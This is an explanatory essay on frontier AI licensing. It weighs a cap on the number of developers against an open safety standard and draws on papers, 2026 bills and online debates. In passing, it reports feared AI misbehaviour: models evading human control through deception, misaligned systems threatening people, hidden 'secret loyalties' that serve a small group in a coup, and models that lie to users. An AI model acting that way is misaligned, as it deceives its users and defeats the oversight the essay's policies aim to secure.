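# Capping the Number of Frontier AI Developers or Licensing Anyone Who Meets a Safety Standard

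## Two ways to decide who may train frontier AI

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some researchers and legislators want to require these companies to get government permission before training the next ones, because they fear what the models may become able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives the examples of helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

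An official can decide whether a company may train frontier AI by checking whether any places are left under a cap, or by checking whether the company meets a safety standard. Under a cap, a company with an excellent safety record is refused if it applies after the last place has been taken. Under a safety standard, that company is licensed no matter how many others already are, and a careless company is refused even if nobody else has applied. Much of the argument about licensing frontier AI is over whether officials should use a cap, a safety standard, both, or neither.

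### What the terms mean

A *frontier developer* is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. This definition is awkward to put in a statute because a regulator who controls training has to know whom the law covers before the model exists, when its capability can't yet be measured.

Legislators have therefore used a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the count includes both the original training run and later training to refine the model.

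Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is a poor measure of capability and is getting worse. For example, o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include the computation that generates artificial training data, or whether to count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. They would base regulation on the company instead, and their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They concede that legislators would have to revise that figure too, though less often.

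Whichever measure legislators choose will determine which companies have to apply, but not which are approved. Where they set the threshold matters more under a cap. A lower threshold makes more companies compete for the same number of places, whereas under a safety standard it only gives officials more applicants to examine.

A *license* here is a government permission that a developer must hold before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing with punishing a company afterwards, and compare it with the permissions governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the making of a model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment, when the model goes into use. Smith notes that a law could require a license at any or all of them. Anderljung and colleagues write that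 a license can cover an activity, such as a single training run, or an entity, meaning the company.

Licensing only deployment would be more familiar, since governments treat new drugs in roughly this way. Both works find it insufficient for frontier AI, because a thief can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without ever releasing it. A dispute about how many developers there should be is mostly about the license a company would need before training a model.

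A *developer cap* is a rule that limits how many organizations may train frontier models, whatever the merits of those left out. Each license under the cap is a *place*. An *entry standard* is a rule that lets any organization train frontier models once it meets stated safety conditions, with no limit on how many qualify. The conditions could include protecting the model against theft and assessing risks before each training run, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, or testing the model at regular intervals during training, as Smith proposes.

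### Six applicants and three places

Capping the number of developers and licensing those that meet a safety standard are separate rules, though people often assume that one requires the other. Suppose six companies apply, named A to F from largest to smallest. Inspectors find that B, C, D and E meet the safety conditions and that A and F do not.

Under a cap of three with no safety test, which companies train depends on how the government gives out the places. If it goes by size, A, B and C train, so the biggest company gets in despite its failings while D and E, both sound, stay out. If it draws lots, only four of the twenty possible trios exclude both A and F, so it has an 80 percent chance of admitting at least one company that the inspectors would have failed.

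With an entry standard and no cap, companies B, C, D and E all train. With both a standard and a cap, only three of those four train, and officials have to turn away the fourth even though it met the standard. With neither rule, all six companies train, including the two that would have failed the standard.

Now make the inspection harder, or the companies worse, so that only C and D pass.

| Rules in force | Who trains if B, C, D and E pass | Who trains if only C and D pass |
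|---|---|---|
| Cap of three only | Any three of the six (A, B and C if size decides) | Any three of the six, at least one of which has failed |
| Entry standard only | B, C, D and E | C and D |
| Both | Three of B, C, D and E | C and D, with one place empty |
| Neither | All six | All six |

When both rules apply, the number of developers is the smaller of the cap and the number of companies that meet the safety standard. With a cap of three, for example, the cap excludes one company if four meet the standard. If only two do, only the standard keeps companies out, and one place is unfilled.

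Suppose a law caps the number of developers at three and also sets safety conditions, but only two companies meet them. Officials can leave the third place empty. But if they chose three because two would be too few for price competition, or would leave the army without a spare supplier, they will feel some pressure to give the place to the best of the companies that failed. The safety conditions would then only rank applicants, not exclude those that fall short. A law that uses both rules therefore needs to say what happens to an unfilled place and make clear that officials don't have to reach the cap.

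### Cases near the line

It isn't always clear whether a proposal is a cap or an entry standard. One way to tell is to ask whether the shutdown of an existing developer could change the decision on the next applicant. If it could, the rule is some form of cap. Under a pure entry standard, the decision would stay the same because the applicant's safety hasn't changed.

A cap of one is the extreme case. The one permitted developer could be a private company, which would then hold a legal monopoly, or a government project. A government project amounts to a cap only if the law forbids everyone else to train frontier AI; otherwise it adds one more developer. A market can also have a single seller without a cap. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly (a market that one supplier can serve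 more cheaply than several), because training costs a great deal and serving each further customer costs very little. If they are right, the number of developers might fall to two or three without any law. A cap of three would then look harmless, and would matter only if a fourth company found a cheaper way to enter the market.

Under an "economic need" test, an official admits a newcomer only if she finds that existing suppliers do not meet demand. The test sets no number of suppliers, but it is still a cap, because a newcomer's chances improve when an existing supplier closes. The official can change the limit at her discretion.

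Very high thresholds are harder to classify, because the same figure can be used either to impose duties on large companies or to keep small ones out. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a framework in June 2026 that would bind a company only if it built a very large model and also passed one of two financial tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the tests are annual AI revenue above $500 million and annual AI research spending above $1 billion. New York likewise reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. In both schemes, companies below the financial threshold escape those duties. If instead only companies with revenue above $500 million were allowed to train, the rule would shut out nearly every newcomer. It would not be a cap by the check above, since a rival's closure would not help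 a poor applicant. It would not be an entry standard in the sense used here either, because it tests wealth rather than safety. But its effect would be close to that of a cap. A compute threshold could also be used in either way.

The most disputed case is the *de facto cap*, an entry standard so costly, slow or unclear that only a few firms can pass it. Smith, who favors licensing, warned that "sprawling and excessively complex regulatory burdens" could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Anderljung and colleagues saw the same danger and suggested subsidies for smaller organizations. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that opposes licensing, accuses Anthropic's chief executive of proposing safety rules that only companies like his own could afford to meet.

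*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter column Amuse on X, is more useful on how a safety standard could turn into a cap. It describes an imaginary city where only three firms qualify to inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The city hasn't banned new bridges, but the shortage of inspectors has much the same effect as a ban. The AI counterpart of the inspector is the *assessor*, an outside body that judges whether a developer meets the safety conditions. If assessors are scarce, each applicant's admission depends on who else is in the queue, and when one drops out the next moves up. The standard then begins to work like a cap, though no legislator voted for one. Training more assessors or writing clearer conditions would fix this, whereas an explicit cap on developers can be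 eased only by changing the number.

### How many developers there are now

Any proposed cap has to be compared with the number of frontier developers that already exist, which depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. *Leading AI companies*, a page kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, puts the number at "a handful". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power of five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all American or American-owned. Epoch AI calls them "five of the world's top frontier AI developers", which allows for others.

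The others are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* names DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba as notable companies. Fortune (2026) adds Tencent and Xiaomi as serious competitors. At one point in mid-July, Chinese companies had six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among AI models. That ranking measures use, which may partly reflect the much lower prices of Chinese models.

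According to Epoch AI's index of model capability, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 through the end of 2025. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. An October 2026 comparison covering only cyberattack and defense skills found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

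A reasonable count for late 2026 is five American developers and up to eight Chinese ones slightly behind. The American figure is debatable, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at five to ten in mid-2025. If it is five, an American cap of three would force two companies out of frontier training, a cap of five would keep the current list as it is, and a cap of ten would have no effect for now.

No law in force appears to cap the number of frontier AI developers. In October 2026 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article calling for licenses, criticized the lack of frontier AI licensing in the United States. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026,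 but the order applied only to Anthropic and did not limit the number of developers. The frontier-model safety bills surveyed in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) don't set a maximum either.

The states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier developers, but they have not capped their number. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will add independent audits from the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to register and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Registration is the closest of these duties to a license, but it does not limit how many developers can register. No cap was found in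 Chinese or European law.

The choice is therefore still open, and either design can be judged on safety, legitimacy and stability. The safety test is whether the design reduces the chance that someone trains a model that does catastrophic harm. The legitimacy test is whether the government can justify its decisions to the courts, the public and the companies it turns away. The stability test is whether the rule would keep working for years despite lobbying, changes of government and changes in the technology.

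## The case for fixing the number of developers

Most people who want to limit the number of frontier developers want only one. They usually write about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the paid work people do, and they would rather have one organization build it slowly than several build it in a hurry. But not all of their reasons require a single developer, and a government might find some of them good enough to justify a cap of three or five.

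### Why fewer developers might be safer

The most common argument for a cap is that it would reduce racing. A company that expects a rival to release a model in March has a motive to skip tests that would delay its own release until May. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that shareholders and limited cash also push companies to hurry, and that companies don't bear all the harm from the accidents they risk. Removing rivals would remove much of the pressure to hurry. The philosopher William MacAskill is most concerned with the end of the race, when AI systems might do the research that improves AI and progress could become extremely fast. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that a developer with no competitors could slow down at that point, and that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely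 valuable. A company with a rival three weeks behind it would find it very hard to slow down or pause. In formal models of racing, covered in a later section, the argument is less straightforward for caps above one.

Fewer developers also means fewer places to steal from. A thief wants a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A reader replying to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) illustrated the point with invented figures. In the example, spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their efforts, and their chance at each falls to 33 percent. But one theft is enough, and their chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent.

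Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of the five security levels that RAND, a research organization, defined. The third level stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but a company needs the fourth or fifth to keep out a determined foreign state. At those levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and tell investigators about their finances and drug use. He doubts that any company would accept this unless the government made its competitors accept it too. A government could impose such rules, and help pay for them, more easily at three companies than at ten.

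Fewer developers are also easier to inspect. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call for constant oversight of advanced training, with some way to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous abilities. An agency with thirty qualified inspectors could post ten at each of three companies, but only three at each of ten. The advantage is smaller if the remaining companies grow to fill the gap, since a developer with three times the staff and data centers takes longer to inspect.

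A handful of developers would also find it easier to agree on a pause. Three companies form three pairs that have to trust each other, whereas ten form forty-five. Another reader of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis argued that with a single project, only a small group would need to be convinced to stop. The same reader added that a government that closely supervised many projects might be able to stop them all anyway. Belfield thinks a single project would also help with hostile states, because it could share some test results with them and perhaps admit their inspectors, as in nuclear arms control. An American cap of three private developers would not by itself create such cooperation, and a pause agreed among those three would not bind Chinese developers.

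### The urn

A reader's reply to Davidson and Hadshar gives an argument for fewer developers that would hold even if nobody raced. The reader compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are *aligned* systems, which pursue what their makers intended, and others are misaligned. The reader argued that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can undo, because attack is easier than defense. A misaligned system could use an engineered pandemic or threaten a few people in important positions, and an aligned system built three months earlier might not be able to stop it. On this view, it would be better to build AGI rarely, inspect each system with great care, and use any aligned system for research that improves the odds that the next one is aligned.

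If each of *n* developers has the same independent chance *p* of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that all do is *p*ⁿ. The table uses a *p* of 20 percent purely for illustration.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Chance that every system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
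| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

People who think one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe will focus on the middle column and want a single developer, while those who think one aligned system is enough to protect everybody will focus on the right-hand column and want several. Hadshar and Davidson lean towards the second view, at least for small numbers. Hadshar said that more projects also means more attempts at alignment, and that she feared a misaligned system with no rivals more than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that a single responsible developer could rescue the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it, or by proving that ordinary training produces dangerous systems. He would rather have five projects of which two succeed than one project with a two-in-five chance of succeeding.

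The reader doubted that a company would give such a valuable secret to its competitors, and had seen no sign over the previous year of companies competing to be safest. Davidson thought the benefit of having several developers would outweigh the danger for the next few years, but conceded that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilization.

The table suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A second developer cuts the chance that every system is misaligned from 20 percent to 4 percent, and a third cuts it below 1 percent. Further developers reduce that chance by almost nothing, while the chance of at least one misaligned system keeps rising. So Davidson's reply, even if accepted, gives little reason to prefer ten developers to three. Davidson wrote later in the same exchange that two projects were probably better than one, and probably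 better than six.

The calculation treats the draws as independent, but frontier developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. If they all succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 20 percent however many there were. The calculation also counts companies, although the danger comes from models. Three developers that each train four models draw twelve balls, as many as twelve developers that train one each. The urn argument therefore supports limiting training at least as well as it supports limiting companies.

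### Who proposes what

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the strictest limit, under which a single consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above 10^24 operations, and would later control the sale of AI chips. That threshold is low by current standards, since New York's is a hundred times higher, and it would be lowered further as developers learned to do more with less computation. The consortium would begin by making safe versions of existing models, and would build stronger ones only if that succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global limit on training computation, which is meant to let the consortium's researchers study how to control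 powerful AI without being drawn into a race.

MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, an organization that several governments created to run communications satellites. The United States and eight other countries would found the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could not make them alone.

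MacAskill wants this project to have a monopoly in law or in practice. In his summary, member countries ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty lets them train a model above 10^27 operations if the project approves and can check that the model won't be able to automate much of AI research. The draft is closer to a licensing system in which a very powerful competitor issues the licenses. MacAskill has also grown more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

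Belfield would get to one project gradually, without banning other companies from training models. The United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership, which he compares to the program that built the F-35 fighter jet. It would train one model as a pilot and expand if that went well. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, so other developers would have to join it, train smaller models or build on the partnership's model. He describes the result as a move from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The arrangement would still work like a cap, because if the partnership closed, its chips would become available to others.

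He compares this partnership with private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate rather than an answer to it.

A narrower monopoly would cover only *pre-training*, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Davidson and Hadshar mention this option, and the discussion beneath their analysis describes it more fully. One project would do all the pre-training and test the result for catastrophic dangers, but it could not sell products or lobby politicians. More than five companies would then adapt its models for different uses and compete for customers. Nobody in the West would race to build a bigger base model,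 and the monopolist would have little direct contact with the public it might exploit. However, later training can also add a lot of ability. If dangerous skills came mostly from that stage, which the monopoly would not cover, the companies would race there instead.

### Ownership and mergers

People who call for nationalizing AI companies are often asking for a change of owner. This need not change the number of developers, since a state could run one laboratory or five. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), for example, the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explains that he wants the state to seize the companies, not rescue them.

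In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders say they think the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy investors but are too useful to lose. They propose that, if the companies fail, the government turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their data centers like water or power utilities. President Trump has said he "might" take government stakes in the same two companies, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of Intel, which gave it no seat on the board. Neither plan would stop other companies from training frontier models.

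Public ownership combined with a ban on private developers would be a true cap. It is also the option most open to Adam Thierer's complaint, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that each revolution in communications technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. Belfield favors a large government role but thinks full nationalization very unlikely. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition.

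Unlike a cap, a merger also doesn't stop new companies from entering. If two of the five American developers merged, a new company could bring the number back to five.

There seems to be no detailed proposal for a cap of two to five independent developers. Hausenloy and colleagues come close, admitting that a single facility might slow down safety research and suggesting a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. But those laboratories would work together under one consortium. One of Hadshar and Davidson's readers preferred an idea from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition coordinates the development of several AGIs, training them simultaneously on separate computers. Davidson mentions in passing that two projects are probably better than one. A legislator who wanted to allow three developers would have to decide which three, and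 what should happen to everyone else, without a detailed plan to copy.

### The objection from concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson make the fullest published argument against a cap of one. They compare a single Western project, in practice an American one, with several projects. They count a project as single only if one organization does all the pre-training, so several companies under strict regulation still count as several projects. This matters because a cap of one could look good merely by comparison with several badly run projects.

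They expect a single project to reduce racing inside the United States, but perhaps not by much. Teams within the project might compete with each other, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Rivals can also push each other towards safety by looking for flaws in each other's systems, publishing safety research to appear responsible, and making safer products if customers can tell the difference. A reader later pointed out that many people, including the reader, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers, though he doubted that a typical government project would do much better. He also said that other conversations had made him more worried about racing.

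Combining American developers into one project could increase or reduce the United States' lead over China. The larger the lead, the less the United States needs to hurry, and putting all American chips into one project might enlarge it. But China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly faster. A single American project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a long lead.

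Davidson and Hadshar think one project would be harder to steal from than several, but a more tempting target, so China might start trying earlier, before the defenses were ready. The project might also be large. If the government merged three laboratories of 100 people each and then hired until the project had 1,000, spies would have more people to bribe than before. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralizing would be more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive.

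Hadshar and Davidson come down against a single project because it would concentrate power. With no competitor, few outsiders would understand the technology well enough to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less need to sell its best systems and could keep them for itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker tools. It would also grow close to the government, because a president has limited attention and can give more of it to each project when there are fewer. Hadshar and Davidson worry particularly about *secret loyalties*, hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or some small group. Such a group might use the AI to carry out a coup. A government could try to prevent this by, for instance, forbidding the project to lobby or requiring it to let other companies sell access to its models. But a later government could drop those policies more easily than it could get rid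 of competitors.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a world government in practice if its systems improved so quickly that nobody else could resist them. A private company is the least likely to reach that position because its own government can see what it is doing and step in, whereas a government project has no such authority above it. The paper still favors a government-led project run by several democracies, on the grounds that companies' rules were never designed for political power and that several governments could restrain one that turned authoritarian. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason not to cap the number of developers at one. For people who expect a single winner whatever the law says, it is a reason to choose that winner carefully.

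Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good. They are very unsure, and they care more about whether either arrangement is well designed. They also list what would change their minds, such as evidence that only a single project could be made secure, or that regulators could not restrain several. One reader thought their conclusion depended on their low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, which they put below 10 percent. The division of power among developers would hardly matter if an AI took that power from them. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the case for centralizing would remain unclear even if the risk were much higher, because centralizing might intensify the race with China.

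Another reader said Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important effect: a single project would be slow, which is an advantage for anyone who wants more time to solve alignment. The reader pointed to fusion power, where progress slowed after funding concentrated on one type of reactor. Others answered that materials and electronics had not been good enough in the 1960s. Davidson and Hadshar had counted bureaucracy as a drawback because it might shrink the lead over China. They accepted that it might buy time, but would rather slow down on purpose than through incompetence.

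A third criticism was that they compare one project with several at the same date, even though one project might have more capable models by then and so attract more spies. Comparing them at the same level of capability would be fairer, and would make the single project look more secure. This correction is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter because, as they replied, the decision to put the whole country's effort into one project would itself show China how much was at stake.

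### Applying the objection to three or five places

Having even a few developers removes much of the worry about power. If three companies train frontier models, two of them can examine the third's claims and may be able to detect a hidden loyalty. Each also has a reason to sell its best systems, because customers could otherwise go to the other two. One reader described how this incentive might fail. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling a model, a sole seller would earn $100 million, and competition would push profits to zero. Every company might then keep its best model to itself. The reader concluded that this was improbable, but a cap would make it somewhat more likely because no newcomer could start selling.

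The problem of closeness to government carries over more fully from one developer to three. A company that holds one of three places depends on the officials who can renew that place or give it to another company, so it has good reason to please them. An administration that wanted a favor would have three companies to ask instead of one, and any of them could refuse and tell the public. This protection is real, but it is weaker if all three fear losing their places.

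The fear of provoking China is weaker with three competing companies, because they look less like a national weapons program than a single company that has absorbed the country's chips. The hoped-for lead would also be smaller. If the government closed two of the five American developers and their chips and engineers did not move to the other three, the United States could lose ground, and the remaining companies would have more reason to hurry.

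A higher cap weakens the objection, but it also reduces some of the benefits. Three companies can still race each other, and in the table the chance of at least one misaligned system is 49 percent with three developers, compared with 20 percent with one. A cap of five, which would leave today's American developers in place, would neither concentrate power further nor slow anyone down.

Security gives the clearest reason for choosing a number in this range. In discussing their analysis, Davidson and Hadshar argued that the US government could probably bring two to five projects up to RAND's fourth security level, and perhaps the fifth. If so, a government could stop at five because it was unable to defend a sixth. But the limit should then rise as the government's capacity grows. And if a sixth company could reach the same level of security at its own expense, a fixed cap would still exclude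 it, even though the reason for doing so was gone.

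## The case for a standard open to anyone who meets it

People who favor an entry standard object that a cap of five companies would shut out a sixth that is just as secure. They argue that the danger comes from what a company does, such as skipping tests or leaving its model weights easy to steal. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to regulate frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly beyond their makers' control. A company can reduce all three dangers by its own conduct, however many competitors it has.

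Drug regulation offers a precedent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, opens with a 1937 case in which an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. It didn't cap the number of drug makers, and a cap would not have prevented the deaths.

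The 1938 law also made companies responsible for producing the evidence. A developer knows far more about its own model than any official does, and *Certified Safe* gives this as one reason to require approval. A company that needs approval has to show its evidence, while a company that already holds a place under a cap with no safety test does not.

An entry standard also gives each rejected company a reason. If an official finds that Juniper, an imaginary newcomer, could not stop its staff from copying a model, Juniper can fix the fault and apply again, or argue in court that the official was mistaken. Under a cap, Juniper could be rejected simply because all the places are taken, and no amount of spending on safety would change that.

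An open standard also protects incumbents less than a cap does. A newcomer that meets the standard can get a license without waiting for anyone to leave, and an incumbent that stops meeting it can lose its license. Under a cap, officials would have to expel an incumbent before they could admit the newcomer. OpenAI, itself an incumbent, accepts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law."

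Finally, with an open standard, nobody has to work out the right number of developers. Davidson argued that question at length and offered only a tentative view. Officials still have to decide how much risk to accept, which is no easier. But if they set the standard too low, they can raise it for everyone, whereas lowering a cap means closing a company that may have done nothing wrong.

### One application from start to finish

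Anderljung and colleagues set out safety standards and treat licensing as one way to enforce them. *Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licenses for training models, running large data centers and building applications. The three proposals are compatible enough to combine into one licensing scheme and follow Juniper through it.

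**Threshold.** Juniper plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which is three times New York's threshold and thirty times ControlAI's threshold of 10^25. *Certified Safe* leaves the figure open. Juniper might try to avoid applying by quietly renting computers, so ControlAI would also license every data center that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Owners would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. A data center of that size would have to run nonstop for more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the license would cover facilities far smaller than anyone would choose for a frontier model. This would make it harder for Juniper to split its run among small suppliers.

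**Safety plan.** ControlAI would ask Juniper how it intends to manage the risks of training and using the model, and how it would shut the model down. Under *Certified Safe*, Juniper would need a *training authorization* before it starts training. Juniper would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's abilities will grow during training, and the regulator would verify that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that stricter standards might also include avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. Because Juniper is a newcomer, its first frontier model would look like an enormous jump from its own earlier work, so it would be fairer for the regulator to compare it with the best models already in use.

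While the model trains, Juniper and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for release, and Juniper proposes an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that the model gives no real help to an amateur trying to make a dangerous virus. To test this, Juniper could ask volunteers to plan harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, half with the model and half without, and compare the results. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine the model as well. The regulator can also test it at intervals during training. If the model proves much more capable than Juniper estimated, Juniper understands it less well than it claimed.

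After training, Juniper runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model passes, Juniper receives a document that states how it may release the model and what it must do afterwards. The regulator's decision can fall within a range described by Anderljung and colleagues, from unrestricted release, to release under added safeguards, to no release.

After Juniper releases a model, users may find abilities that the tests missed, or someone may attach a new tool that makes the model more dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues would have Juniper repeat the risk assessment whenever important new information appears. ControlAI would also license companies that build applications on Juniper's model. Each company would declare what its application is for, and new applications that closely resembled licensed ones would get automatic approval.

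In ControlAI's scheme, a board of experts could order a dangerous model or application to be shut down. If a suspension only took Juniper's product off the market, the company could still use the model internally, an evasion that *Certified Safe* also warns about.

The conditions in a scheme like this could exclude everyone. ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it already saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development. Read strictly, ControlAI's condition might therefore exclude some or all of the existing American developers. Supporters of a very strict standard may want that, but it would be close to a ban.

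### The American proposals of 2026

Five prominent American proposals appeared in 2026. As their sponsors or the press have described them, none would require a license before training. Only one clearly requires a license at all, and that license is for deployment. The others impose duties such as testing and reporting.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties grow with their size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue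 above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an assessor to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill requires large developers to register but not to get a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file and a paid fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives officials no safety test they could use to refuse it. The duty begins 90 days after a company first counts as large, so a newcomer can start training before it files anything. Only the assessors need a license, which they get from the Department of Commerce.

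Assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the assessor has seven more days to decide whether the response is adequate. If it isn't, the company can usually keep training. The bill sets fines for companies that break their own safety plans, refuse access to an assessor or fail to respond. It lists no fine for failing the assessment, though later regulations might require corrections.

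Under a separate power, the commerce secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days, a final one lasts 90, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. So under this bill the state has to show that training is dangerous, whereas in *Certified Safe* the company has to meet the regulator's conditions before training begins.

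Supporters of the bill like this division of work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that specialist assessors have more expertise and capacity than a government department, and that the department can set their qualifications and step in only for emergencies. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, says assessors would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licenses if their work failed. Under the bill's text, an assessor can indeed lose its license when a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. That gives assessors a strong reason to report faults. They would have much less to fear from lawsuits, because victims could sue a licensed assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

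Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose something much stricter. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Until then, the effect on new training would be like a cap of zero. Once the department was running, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That approval would be a license, but for deployment rather than training.

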